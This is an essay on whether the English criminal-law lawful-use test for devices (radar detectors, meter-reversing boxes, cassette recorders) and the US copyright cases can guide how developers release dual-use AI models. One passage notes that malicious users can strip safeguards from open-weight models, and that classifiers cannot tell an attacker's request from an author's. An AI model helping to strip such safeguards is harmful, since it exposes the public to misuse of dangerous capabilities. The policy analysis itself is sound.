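# Can the lawful-use test for devices guide the release of dual-use AI capabilities?

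## What the lawful-use test asks and what a release decision is

The lawful-use test is a rule of thumb in English criminal law for deciding whether someone encourages crime by selling a device. It is commonly stated as "The test is whether there is a lawful use for the device." In one stock example, a recording machine passes because its owner can record plenty of things without infringing copyright. In another, a radar detector, which warns drivers of police speed checks, fails because its only use is supposedly to help drivers escape detection.

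That wording is from an encyclopedia's summary, which cites no case for it. The High Court did decide a case about a radar detector, *Invicta Plastics Limited v Clare*, in 1976. A reader would have to check the judgments to see whether the judges in that case or any other asked the question in this form.

AI developers now face a similar question. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer fix them or a thief exploit them. A capability with both lawful and harmful uses is called dual use. When a developer decides who may have such a capability, the fact that it has lawful uses is an obvious argument for releasing it to everyone. The strength of that argument depends on what "has a lawful use" means and on what exactly the developer is releasing.

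### Incitement

The test belongs to the law of incitement, an offence that judges developed over centuries without an Act of Parliament. A person committed incitement by persuading or encouraging someone else to commit a crime, intending that they commit it, even if the crime never happened. By contrast, the High Court explained in *Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), someone who only helped, without encouraging the crime, was not liable if the other person never committed it. Parliament abolished incitement in England and Wales on 1 October 2008 and replaced it with new offences of encouraging or assisting crime, according to the official notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007*.

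In *R v Jones* (2010), a Court of Appeal case about events from the last months of the old offence, Lord Justice Leveson adopted a description of the inciter as someone who "seeks to influence the mind of another", whether by suggestion, request, argument, persuasion or an appeal to greed. The inciter had to take some positive step aimed at getting the other person to commit a crime, and the act urged had to be a crime.

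*Jones* shows that the nature of the goods may do little to decide whether their seller commits an offence. James Jones ran a shop in Blackpool called Grow Republic, which sold smoking paraphernalia and equipment for growing plants in water instead of soil. An undercover police officer, posing as a novice cannabis grower, visited several times and asked for advice. Jones pointed to notices about the law, would not discuss cannabis, and gave detailed growing advice that was ostensibly about tomatoes. A jury convicted him on four counts of inciting the production of cannabis, and he received ten months in prison. Both sides agreed on appeal that offering goods which customers could use illegally "is not enough". A garden centre selling the same equipment would commit no offence. The Court of Appeal nonetheless upheld the conviction, because the jury could find that the talk of tomatoes was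 a pretence and that Jones was teaching a customer to grow cannabis and meant him to do it.

So equipment with a lawful use was part of an incitement because of what the seller said about it. This suggests that the lawful-use test may govern only what a court can infer from the sale itself. If a device has no lawful use, anyone who advertises it is in effect inviting customers to break the law, since they can do nothing else with it. If it has a lawful use, the court can't draw that inference, and a prosecutor needs other evidence of encouragement. On this view, a device's lawful use doesn't give the seller a general licence to sell it to anyone or promote it in any way they like.

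### Three readings of "has a lawful use"

The phrase can mean at least three things: that some lawful use is conceivable, however rare; that people make substantial lawful use of the thing in practice; or that its main purpose is lawful. The third is the stricter main-purpose test, which a thing fails if someone designed, adapted or sold it mainly for crime, even if it also has some lawful use.

A crowbar illustrates the difference. Builders use crowbars to lift floorboards and open crates, and burglars use them to force doors. Suppose someone grinds the end of a crowbar so that it slips under a common type of window catch, and advertises it for break-ins. The altered bar will still open a crate, and fire crews may like it and buy most of the stock. The answers then differ as follows.

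| The bar and its buyers | Any conceivable lawful use? | Substantial lawful use in practice? | Lawful main purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bar; builders buy most of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary bar, sold without comment; burglars buy nearly all of them | Yes | No | Yes, going by design and advertising |
| Altered bar, advertised for break-ins; fire crews buy most of them | Yes | Yes | No |
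| Altered bar, advertised for break-ins; burglars buy nearly all of them | Yes | No | No |

If any conceivable lawful use counts, the answer is the same on every line. It would probably be the same for a radar detector, since an engineer could buy one to study the circuit. Anyone who thinks the radar detector fails must therefore be reading the test more narrowly, even if the sentence about "a lawful use" seems broader.

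The substantial-use reading is stricter, but applying it requires facts about buyers, which a seller may not have before the first sale. It is also unclear whether "substantial" refers to a share or a quantity. If a million people buy a tool and 5% of them use it lawfully, the lawful users are a small minority, but there are 50,000 of them.

The main-purpose test is easier to apply in advance, because a device's design and advertising can be inspected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* describes one law that works this way. It bans sending devices that are "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications through the mail or across state lines. It also bans advertising any device as a means of secret interception. Advertising an ordinary microphone for eavesdropping could therefore break the law, even if the microphone isn't primarily useful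 for that. The result of the main-purpose test can depend on whether one judges the device or its advertising.

English law deals with actual crowbars differently, by looking at the person holding one. An older statute listed the "key, picklock, crow, jack, bit" among housebreaking implements, and a person found with one at night had to prove a lawful excuse. Its modern counterpart, section 25 of the Theft Act 1968, *Going equipped for stealing, etc*, instead covers any article that a person carries away from home for use in burglary or theft. Proof that someone made or adapted the article for burglary or theft is evidence of what the carrier meant to do with it. An altered bar therefore makes a conviction easier, but carrying an ordinary bar or a bent coat hanger for such use is also an offence.

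### What a developer decides at release

A release decision is the choice of who gets an AI model or capability, in what form and with what safeguards. A criminal court judges what one seller did and intended, while a developer decides in advance for users it has never met. A developer that releases a model will seldom intend its users' crimes, and incitement required intent. The lawful-use test could therefore help only as a borrowed rule for sorting capabilities, and its usefulness for that purpose has to be shown.

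*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an influential account of release options by the researcher Irene Solaiman. Her range runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and downloadable models to fully open ones, and the developer gives up more control at each step. Four options matter most here.

With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can set rules, watch for abuse and cut off an account. It can also check requests before they reach the model by using a classifier, a program that flags those that may be harmful.

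Vetted access is narrower. The developer checks who users are and what they want the capability for, and admits only those it approves. It may then relax safeguards that would hinder, for example, a professional security team.

Open weights are at the other end. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. In exchange, hospitals can keep patient data on their own premises, and researchers can examine the inside of a model in ways that hosted access does not allow.

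The remaining option is not to release the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a tiered approach to open weights, says a developer should defer release whenever it cannot make release safe. A developer that withholds a model can at least still choose one of the other options later.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used several of these options for closely related systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported in June that the company had initially thought its Mythos model too dangerous to release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this was because people could misuse its cybersecurity and biology abilities to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. The public version, Claude Fable, has safeguards that block or limit its performance in those areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and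 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, states that the two are "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

This is a problem for a test that looks only at the device. The underlying model has a lawful use in both products, so the result is the same for both. Yet the developer made two different decisions about the model, which differed in the safeguards and the users.

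The lawful-use test also grew up around goods, such as radar detectors, that leave the seller's control once they are sold. Open weights are the closest equivalent in AI, although users can also make unlimited copies of them. With hosted access, the developer runs the model for each request and can refuse a customer. This difference matters a great deal to a release decision, even though the lawful-use test doesn't take it into account.

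### Four things to judge

When people ask whether "the AI" has a lawful use, they may mean a general-purpose model, an adapted model, a service built on a model, or a single request.

A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters, translating and writing software. It passes the lawful-use test on all three readings because it has conceivable lawful uses, has substantial ones, and wasn't built mainly for crime. It would still pass if it could also design a dangerous pathogen. The test is therefore little help in deciding how to release the model, since the result is the same however dangerous the model becomes.

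An adapted model is one that someone has given further training, or add-on files, to make it do one particular thing better. Its purpose can be much narrower than the original model's, and the comparison with the altered crowbar is fairly close. Tse and colleagues warn that malicious users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and pass the result on, so that one person's alteration reaches many others. The main-purpose test looks well suited to that problem, but less so to another they describe, in which ordinary, well-meant further training accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. A model adapted in that way has a lawful main purpose and may still be more dangerous than the original.

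A service is a product, such as an app or website, that someone builds on a model, with its own instructions, customers and advertising. Two services built on the same model can have quite different purposes. Evidence about a service most closely resembles the evidence in *Jones*, where the court considered the make-up of the shop and what the shopkeeper told his customer. It may be possible to condemn a service without objecting to the model it runs on.

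Even a single request, the smallest unit, is often dual-use. "Find a flaw in this program that would let an outsider in" could come from the program's author or from a thief, in identical words. A classifier given only the words cannot tell the two apart, which is a large part of the case for vetted access. Judging requests one at a time can also miss what a series of them would reveal. The trial judge in *Jones* looked at each conversation but held that their effect was cumulative, so the jury could find that all of them were about cannabis, even if Jones talked of tomatoes.

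To sort any of these four, the lawful-use test has to pass some instances and fail others, and the ones it fails should be those there is good reason to hold back. The test seems unlikely to do this for general-purpose models on any reading of "lawful use". For adapted models, services and requests, much depends on which reading the courts and Parliament have used.

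## The radar detector case

The stock example is *Invicta Plastics Ltd v Clare*. Invicta made Radatec, a car receiver that sounded a warning when it picked up certain radio transmissions, including those of police speed checks. The company advertised it in a motoring magazine. On 15 January 1975 magistrates at St Albans convicted the company and a second defendant of four offences of incitement. Both appealed to the Divisional Court, a bench of High Court judges that, in this kind of appeal, accepts the magistrates' findings of fact and decides whether they got the law right. The court upheld the convictions. LCCSA's *INVICTA PLASTICS LTD v CLARE* (1975), a digest entry from an association of London criminal solicitors, dates the decision to 2 December 1975 and lists the judges as Lord Widgery (the Lord Chief Justice), Mr Justice Park and Mr Justice May.

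Invicta argued that its advertisement only invited readers to find out more about the product. The judges read the advertisement as a whole and took it as encouragement to use the detector. John Patten, a Home Office minister, later described the case the same way, telling an MP in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1990) that the courts had properly convicted a company of inciting "people who read the advertisement".

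### What Invicta encouraged its readers to do

The crime in question was using radio equipment without a licence. Section 1(1) of the Wireless Telegraphy Act 1949 made it an offence to use "any apparatus for wireless telegraphy" without a licence from the Secretary of State. A radar detector is a radio receiver, so a motorist who switched one on without a licence committed the offence, whether or not they were speeding or planned to speed.

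The offence didn't depend on drivers escaping detection, although that was probably why people wanted a detector. If Invicta had advertised a receiver for following tagged deer, and the law had required a licence for that too, the magistrates could have convicted on the same reasoning. This is quite different from the usual explanation, which is that the detector fails the lawful-use test because it only helps drivers escape detection.

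The detector technically had a lawful use in 1975. The Act banned unlicensed use, so a motorist with a licence could have used one lawfully, however unlikely the government was to grant that licence. The case therefore cannot support the reading on which any conceivable lawful use is enough. The judges did not need to choose among the readings, because they had to decide only whether the advertisement encouraged its readers to commit a crime, and the ordinary reader of a motoring magazine had no licence for a radar detector.

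The result depended on both the advertisement and the lack of a lawful use. The advertisement was the encouragement that incitement requires. The licensing law made the encouraged act a crime. It also ruled out an innocent reading of the advertisement, because the ordinary use of the detector was itself the offence.

The common wording of the lawful-use test therefore goes beyond the case. It treats one reason for the result as the whole test, and it changes the crime from advertising a device to selling one. This change seems to have happened gradually as people retold the case. In 1990 Patten spoke of a company that advertised. A short published summary of *Invicta Plastics Limited v Clare* refers to people "advertising and selling" detectors. In January 1995 Jim Norton, chief executive of the Radiocommunications Agency, which then regulated civil radio, made a broader claim in a letter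 printed in Hansard (1995). He wrote that, according to the courts, anyone who offers for sale radio equipment "which cannot be lawfully used" incites the public to break the 1949 Act.

Norton's version would make a shopkeeper guilty for displaying a detector with a price tag, even if he said nothing about it. Perhaps a court would have agreed, since a price tag is a kind of invitation and a customer could do little with the detector except use it. But *Invicta* concerned a magazine advertisement, so the judges did not have to decide whether displaying a detector for sale was enough.

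Norton had a practical reason to rely on incitement. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 1967 let ministers ban the sale, import, manufacture or possession of radio equipment that could interfere with other people's transmissions, but Norton explained that they could not use this power against most detectors, because those only receive. Incitement was the only way left to stop sales, and it worked only while using a detector was a crime.

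### How detectors became lawful

By the time of Norton's letter, the offence at the centre of *Invicta* no longer covered detectors. In 1989 the government made the Wireless Telegraphy Apparatus (Receivers) (Exemption) Regulations, under which people no longer needed a licence for most radio receivers, including radar detectors. LCCSA say that the regulations "appeared to have overruled this decision", which is a little too strong. The regulations made the act that Invicta had advertised legal, but they did not affect the reasoning that advertising an illegal act can amount to encouraging it.

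Hardly anyone in government seems to have noticed. Patten's answer in December 1990, after the regulations, still described using a detector without a licence as an offence. Norton's letter, more than four years later, relied on a different rule, section 5(b) of the 1949 Act, which prohibited using equipment for "unauthorised reception". The police also relied on that rule and occasionally prosecuted drivers under it.

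Magistrates at Marylebone convicted one of those drivers, David Foot, in July 1996, and Knightsbridge Crown Court dismissed his appeal in January 1997. Foot then went to the Divisional Court, which decided *Regina v Knightsbridge Crown Court ex parte Foot* on 29 January 1998. Section 5(b) made it an offence to use radio equipment without authority in order to learn the contents, sender or addressee of a "message". Foot's device could detect a radar beam but could not decode anything. The judges had to decide whether a police radar beam is a message.

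The prosecution argued first that the beam counted as a signal, which the Act treated as a kind of message, and second that the passing car sent information back to the police officer, who was therefore the addressee. Lord Justice Simon Brown rejected both arguments, according to a law report posted to a drivers' forum in *What is the law on Radar Detectors?* (BuRR, 2002). He held that a signal under the Act has to convey a warning or information to another person, and that an officer who points a beam at a car and measures the reflection is not exchanging messages with the car. He found it tempting to outlaw "the anti-social use of such devices", but thought that this would stretch the words of the section to breaking point. In his view, whoever drafted the 1989 regulations had probably overlooked the gap, and it was up to the government to close it with new regulations.

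Courts had already held that people broke the same section by tuning a receiver to the fire brigade's messages (1973) and a scanner to the police channel (1996). A scanner can pick up many things that anyone may listen to, while a radar detector does one job, which the judge in *Foot* considered anti-social. Yet the scanner's owner had committed a crime and the detector's owner had not. The section dealt with what a person did with equipment, not with whether the equipment itself was good or bad.

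Ministers accepted the result reluctantly. When asked in November 1998 what restrictions applied to the sale and use of detectors, the Home Office minister Paul Boateng answered "None apply" (Hansard 1998), but officials were considering a ban. By April 2002 the transport department had consulted on banning detectors in vehicles, and its minister David Jamieson admitted that successive governments had believed detectors were illegal until the court ruled otherwise (Hansard 2002). Parliament later passed a section of the Road Safety Act 2006 that would let ministers impose a ban, but motorists in Britain can still lawfully own and use radar detectors in 2026. The law on jammers, which interfere with police equipment rather than just detecting it, is less clear.

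So the radar detector, the textbook example of a device without a lawful use, has had one for more than thirty years. It gained one when the government changed a licensing rule, apparently without thinking about detectors. Neither its design nor people's reasons for buying it had to change. For the next nine years, any minister asked whether detectors had a lawful use would have given the wrong answer.

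Whether radar detectors have a lawful use also depends on the country. France bans their ownership, use and sale, Germany allows people to own them but not to use them in a moving car, and New Zealand allows both. A shop can follow local law, but a developer that publishes an AI model on the internet faces all of these legal systems at once, so anyone applying the lawful-use test would first have to specify where and when the use must be lawful.

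A more basic difficulty with using the test to prevent harm is that it depends on legality, which can differ from harm. Using an unlicensed receiver could be a crime even if it hurt nobody, and using a detector can be lawful even if it encourages dangerous driving. In 1975 the test happened to rule out a device that many people would condemn for other reasons. Those reasons were no stronger or weaker in 1990, when the test no longer ruled it out.

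### Does a detector make drivers slow down?

People who defend radar detectors often argue that a driver who hears the warning slows down. If so, the device helps people obey the speed limit, which is clearly a lawful use. This argument would not have helped Invicta, because unlicensed motorists committed the offence by listening, whether or not they then slowed down. Owners don't need the argument now, because listening is legal. It still matters to someone asking what a detector is for, apart from the licensing rules.

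Some drivers exceed the speed limit without noticing, and a radar detector may remind them to check their speedometer. If any conceivable lawful use counts, one such driver is enough for the device to pass the lawful-use test. But a detector sounds where police are measuring speed, which may not be where speeding is most dangerous, and it does little for drivers already below the limit. It is most useful to people who want to speed where police aren't measuring.

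Suppose a motorist who used to drive at 70 mph on a 50-mile motorway journey buys a radar detector. The motorist now drives at 85 mph, slowing to 70 for half a mile at each of two speed checks. The detector makes this driver slow down for one mile but drive faster than before for the other 49. Suppose another motorist always drove at 85 mph, even through speed checks. With a detector, this driver slows down for one mile and goes no faster anywhere else. Whether detectors make the roads safer depends on how many owners resemble each driver and how much they change their speed.

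In 1998, Boateng reported that government scientists had tested radar detectors and found them "largely unreliable and ineffective". The detectors' warnings often came too late, after the police equipment had registered the car. Boateng still expected detectors to encourage speeding, because drivers would believe they could avoid being caught.

These findings are a problem for both sides. A late warning does little to help drivers slow down in time, but it also does little to help them escape the police, which was supposed to be the detector's only use. The danger Boateng described came from drivers' beliefs about the device, so it could exist even if the device didn't work. The tests measured how well detectors performed, but settling the argument would require measuring how fast people drive with and without them.

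The slow-down argument looks weak under the main-purpose test. A manufacturer that builds a receiver to detect police radar, and sells it on that basis, is offering advance notice of the police. The customer responds to that notice by driving slower for a short distance. This still doesn't show that the device's main purpose is criminal, because that would require identifying the crime the notice serves. The obvious candidate is speeding, but Invicta's convictions were for something else.

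### Black boxes and cable television

Other devices are better examples than the radar detector of a device with no honest use. In the 1980s the courts dealt with several people who made or sold "black boxes", which a householder could connect to an electricity meter to make it run backwards, so that the supplier charged for less electricity than the household had used. In 1985 the House of Lords decided *Regina v Hollinshead; Dettlaff, Griffiths*, which concerned boxes whose "sole purpose" was to reverse meters.

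No licence would have made the ordinary use of such a box honest, because a householder who uses one cheats the electricity supplier. It is also hard to imagine a minister exempting black boxes by accident, as seems to have happened with radar detectors. A judgment that something has no lawful use is therefore more likely to last when the use defrauds someone than when it breaches a licensing rule. Even in this clear case, prosecutors had considerable trouble establishing the seller's guilt.

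In *R v James and Ashford*, also from 1985, the law required an inciter to encourage the person who would commit the crime. A maker who sold black boxes to a middleman did not, simply by making that sale, encourage the householders who would eventually use them. The middleman was already willing to buy, and the householders might never have heard of the maker. The boxes had no honest use, but that did not mean the maker had encouraged the householders.

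This helps to explain why the advertisement mattered so much in *Invicta*. A manufacturer that only supplied detectors to shops would have been in much the same position as the maker of the black boxes. But Invicta addressed motorists directly by advertising in a magazine.

In *Regina v Hollinshead*, the prosecution alleged a conspiracy to aid and abet, that is, an agreement to help other people commit an offence. The Court of Appeal acquitted the defendants because no such conspiracy existed under the Criminal Law Act 1977. It added that wholesalers would in any case be too remote from the eventual fraud.

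The House of Lords reversed this on different grounds. It did not decide whether people could conspire to aid and abet, because the defendants had committed the older, judge-made offence of conspiracy to defraud. They had agreed to put into circulation devices that would be used to cheat the electricity suppliers. The boxes had no other purpose, which was powerful evidence of what the defendants had agreed to do. But the crime was the dishonest agreement, which requires at least two people, so someone who made the same boxes alone for the same customers could not have been guilty of it.

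The question the House of Lords left open reached the Court of Appeal in 2008, in a case about goods that did have lawful uses. The defendants in *Regina v Kenning, Blackshaw, Fenwick* sold materials that people could use to grow cannabis. They displayed a notice warning customers not to, and then told undercover police officers about the profits to be made. The court quashed their convictions, holding that an agreement merely to aid and abet an offence was not a criminal conspiracy under the 1977 Act. That reasoning did not depend on the nature of the goods, so it would presumably also have protected an agreement to supply single-purpose devices, unless the agreement was also a fraud.

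Of these cases, the cable-television case is the nearest to a conviction for supply. Over three months, the defendant in *R v Maxwell-King* and his company made and supplied 20 devices at £30 each plus VAT. A subscriber who connected one to a set-top box could watch every channel, including those they had not paid for. Law Gazette's *Incitement to commit computer misuse offence* reports that he pleaded guilty to inciting an offence under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which then covered altering a computer's contents without authority. The trial judge sentenced him to four months in prison.

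He appealed only against the sentence. In November 2000 the Court of Appeal called his conduct dishonest and "a form of theft", but thought the business too small to justify prison. It replaced the prison term with 150 hours of community service, taking into account his guilty plea, his previous good character and the £10,000 his company had to pay towards prosecution costs. Because he had admitted the offence, nobody had to argue about whether making and supplying the devices was enough to incite the customers. The case is evidence that prosecutors and defence lawyers thought the charge realistic, but it is weak authority for the claim that supply alone is a crime.

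### Was supply alone enough?

None of these decisions establishes that a person committed incitement merely by supplying a device with no lawful use. Invicta had advertised its device, the defendants in *Hollinshead* had agreed to defraud, and Maxwell-King had pleaded guilty. *James and Ashford* suggests that supply alone is not incitement, at least where the maker supplies a middleman rather than the user.

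*R v Jones*, the case of the Blackpool shopkeeper, does not settle the point either, because the two sides' agreement about offering goods for sale did not cover goods that customers can *only* use illegally. However, Lord Justice Leveson made a remark relevant to such goods at the start of the judgment, observing that it was not illegal to sell cannabis-growing equipment, books on how to grow the plant "or, indeed, cannabis seeds".

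Cannabis seeds are comparable to the radar detector of 1975. A customer may keep the seeds, but planting them without a licence is an offence, as switching on the detector without a licence was. If the lack of an ordinary lawful use were enough to convict the seller, selling the seeds should have been a clear case of incitement. The Court of Appeal treated the sale as lawful, provided that the seller did not go on to encourage growing. Leveson was describing the background and did not have to decide the point, so the remark is not conclusive, but it suggests that the court looked for encouragement in what the seller said and did, even when the goods had one obvious and illegal use.

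The nature of the goods still mattered in proving intention. Jones's lawyer argued that Jones merely wanted to sell the equipment and did not care what the undercover officer did with it. The trial judge thought the jury could reject this, because Jones knew what the equipment was for and the whole exercise would otherwise be "pointless". A jury could draw the same inference more easily about someone who sells a black box for reversing electricity meters, who would find it hard to show that he did not care how it was used, than about a seller of garden lamps, who can plausibly be indifferent to what customers grow under them. Even after proving that the seller wanted the crime to happen, a prosecutor would have had to show that the seller encouraged it.

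## The twin-deck cassette recorder and other copying machines

In the stock example, a recording machine passes the lawful-use test. That machine is very probably the twin-deck cassette recorder that the electronics company Amstrad sold in the 1980s, which could copy one cassette directly onto another at high speed. Record companies sued Amstrad and lost in the House of Lords in May 1988 (*C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc*, 1988).

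This was a civil case. Copying a record at home infringed its copyright, but was generally a civil wrong rather than a crime. When the record companies accused Amstrad of incitement, they mainly meant that it shared its customers' civil liability. The result is therefore only indirect evidence of how a criminal court would have ruled on the same machine.

### A machine that most owners used unlawfully

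The British Phonographic Industry (BPI), the record companies' trade body, argued that it was unlawful to make recording equipment that the public would use to copy records still in copyright. Even if it was lawful, the BPI argued, Amstrad must not advertise the equipment in a way that encouraged copying. Amstrad and the retailer Dixons replied that they could make and sell any recording equipment they could devise, and advertise its advantages.

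Lord Templeman, who gave the main speech, explained why BPI was pursuing a manufacturer. It could track down commercial pirates because they offered their copies for sale. Home copiers were almost impossible to detect, and suing one would hardly deter the others. A home copier could put a £5 or £10 recording on a blank tape that cost less than £1. The public bought about 40 million recordings in 1984 and about 70 million blank tapes. People used some of the tapes lawfully, but Lord Templeman reckoned that there were two infringing copies for every authorised one. His ratio is best taken as a rough estimate, because it implies that people made 80 million infringing copies from fewer than 70 million new tapes, so they must often have put more than one recording on a tape or reused old tapes.

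It also covers the whole country, including people who copied on other companies' machines. But *Copyright Infringement in the Digital Society* (2002), an article from SCL, a society of technology lawyers, quotes a remark from the case that it was "statistically certain" that most, though not all, of Amstrad's consoles were used for unlawful home copying.

The recorder had lawful uses. Its owner could play cassettes, copy a tape of their own band, or copy a record so old that its copyrights had expired. It therefore easily passes a test that counts any conceivable lawful use. Whether it had substantial lawful use in practice depends on what is measured. Most owners infringed copyright, but they presumably spent far more hours listening to music than copying it. The lawful share would be much smaller for the tape-to-tape feature alone. Amstrad would have found the main-purpose test the hardest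 to pass, because a high-speed link between two decks is useful for little except copying cassettes, and most of the cassettes people wanted to copy were probably in copyright.

### Why the claims failed

In 1985 Amstrad asked the High Court to declare that its machines were lawful. In *Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc v British Phonographic Industry Limited*, Mr Justice Whitford refused, holding that Amstrad was authorising its customers' infringements and might be inciting them. The Court of Appeal disagreed that October, holding that Amstrad did not share its customers' liability merely because it knew, or even intended, that they would infringe copyright. But it still refused the declaration, because Amstrad might be committing a criminal offence. Meanwhile, the record companies brought their own action, which reached the House of Lords. A note in a summary of an older case, *The Koursk*,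 describes this action as an attempt to stop Amstrad selling twin-deck machines without reasonable precautions against infringement.

The claim about authorising rested on the Copyright Act 1956, which gave copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works and to authorise others to do so. BPI needed "authorise" to include making copying easy. A few years earlier, Whitford himself had taken a narrower view in *CBS Inc v Ames Records and Tapes Ltd*, a case about a shop that lent out records and sold discounted blank tapes. He held that only someone who has authority, or claims to have it, can authorise an act, and that enabling or even encouraging the act does not amount to authorising it. The Lords reasoned similarly. Amstrad could not give customers permission to copy records, and no customer would have thought it could.

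The incitement claim was closer to the lawful-use test. Lord Templeman accepted that a person who brings about an infringement by "inducement, incitement or persuasion" shares liability for it. He thought Amstrad's advertisements might persuade someone to buy the recorder, but the buyer would decide later, at home, whether to copy anything unlawfully. An inciter would normally also have to bring about a particular infringement, and Amstrad had addressed only the public at large. SCL quotes the Lords as calling the advertising "hypocritical and disingenuous".

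The Lords cited the radar detector case, according to a published summary of *Invicta Plastics Limited v Clare*, but the citation alone doesn't make the two decisions a single test. Their results are easy to reconcile on the facts. The use Invicta advertised was a crime for practically every reader, while Amstrad's customers could use the recorder every day without breaking any law. The kind of proceedings also mattered. In an earlier round of the Amstrad action, *CBS Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that only the Attorney General could ask a civil court to enforce the criminal law as such. So proof that Amstrad was inciting crime would not by itself have entitled BPI to stop the sales.

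Amstrad's lack of control after the sale helped it on both claims. Once a recorder had left the shop, Amstrad could not see or prevent what the owner copied. SCL report that the shop in *Ames* won for the same reason. It is hard to say that a seller permits something it has no power to forbid, or takes part in a decision that the buyer makes alone. But Amstrad did control the design, and it could have left out the fast link between the decks.

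### The American cases

The U.S. Supreme Court had already decided a similar case and has since returned to the subject twice. Its decisions are foreign law and, like *Amstrad*, concern civil liability for copyright infringement, but they address some problems the Lords did not have to consider.

In *Sony v Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder. The court held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The main noninfringing use was recording a television programme to watch later. Some programme makers, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Mr Rogers, were happy for viewers to do this, and the court held that it was fair use even where the copyright owner objected. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability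 in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority worded its standard in three ways in three consecutive sentences. The first referred to products in wide legitimate use, and the second required only that a product be capable of such use. The difference matters for a new product, which may be capable of many lawful uses before anyone has bought it. The vote was five to four, and Ochoa recounts that the justices had first voted five to four the other way.

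*MGM v Grokster* (2005) involved two companies that gave away file-sharing software. People could share lawful files with it, but they mainly used it to infringe copyright. A lower court thought the lawful uses protected the companies under *Sony*. The Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that *Sony* only stops a court from inferring guilty intent from the product alone. A company that promotes its product for infringement is liable however many lawful uses the product has. As evidence of intent, the court cited the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, their failure to try to filter out infringing files, and their advertising income, which rose as more people used the software. The court added that the failure to filter would not have been enough on its own.

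On 25 March 2026 the court applied these rules to an internet provider with about six million subscribers, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to infringe copyright. Cox responded with warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service altogether after 13 notices. During that time it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

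All nine justices found for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider either induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had done neither, and it was not liable merely because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

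The second route is close to the lawful-use test, except that the lawful use must be substantial. A provider whose service has plenty of lawful uses avoids only that route to liability, and can still be liable for promoting the unlawful uses. *Jones*, the case of the Blackpool shopkeeper, had the same result in English criminal law.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with limiting liability to these two routes. She would also have considered whether Cox had aided its customers' infringements. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable for the shooting even without wanting it to happen. She thought Cox lacked that certainty about its customers, because a notice identified only the connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

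### Protecting general tools

The argument for a lenient test is that it protects people who use a tool lawfully. If people harmed by some users could stop its sale, they could keep everyone else from using it too. The majority in *Sony* wanted to protect copyright without restricting trade in "substantially unrelated areas of commerce". Film studios had no particular interest in whether parents could record Mr Rogers, so it would have made little sense to let the studios decide. A record company in BPI's position lost money when people copied its records and gained nothing when a student taped a lecture, so it could reasonably have wanted to ban a recorder that did far more good than harm.

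The people harmed may also misjudge the harm. SCL note that recording programmes to watch later enlarged the studios' audience. The owner of the shop in *Ames* gave evidence that his lending scheme had increased album sales, though he had an interest in saying so. Timing is a further difficulty. Ochoa reports that Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the *Sony* trial and had bought about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. A ban at the start would have prevented most of those sales, and nobody would have learned how people would use the machines.

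The main objection is that a lenient test lets sellers profit from misuse they know about. Amstrad presumably sold more recorders because people could copy music with them. The record companies produced statements from Cox employees who preferred keeping subscribers' money to acting on the notices. PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels* quotes the head of the American record industry's trade body, who complained after the ruling that Cox had "knowingly facilitated theft". Sotomayor argued that, under the majority's rule, a provider may sell a connection even to a customer who tells it that another provider has just cut him off after years of piracy.

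This objection is much stronger against Sotomayor's provider than against Amstrad. Amstrad had no practical way to turn away infringing customers while serving the others, so a rule against selling to infringers would have stopped it from selling the recorder at all. The internet provider can refuse the self-confessed pirate without cutting off anyone else. The argument about vetoes is therefore a good reason to let a general tool stay on the market, but little reason to excuse a supplier who knowingly serves a particular wrongdoer. A court could accept the whole argument and still think *Cox* went too far.

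Governments can also make sellers pay for misuse without banning the tool. According to SCL, by 2002 every EU member except the UK, Ireland and Luxembourg had imposed a levy on blank tapes and gave the proceeds to copyright owners. A levy compensates the people harmed, although a student taping a lecture pays it too. It works reasonably well because the loss from home copying is mostly financial. Compensating people for an engineered disease would be much harder, which is one reason to consider the size of the possible harm as well as the lawful uses.

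### When the supplier keeps control

Ochoa criticises the majority in *Cox* for treating a service like a product. Sony sold a video recorder once and had no further dealings with its owner. An internet provider supplies its customers every day, so it may learn that one of them is infringing copyright and then have to decide whether to keep serving them. In Ochoa's view, *Sony* settled what a seller must know at the time of sale, and the court in *Cox* should have considered separately what a provider must do once it learns of infringement.

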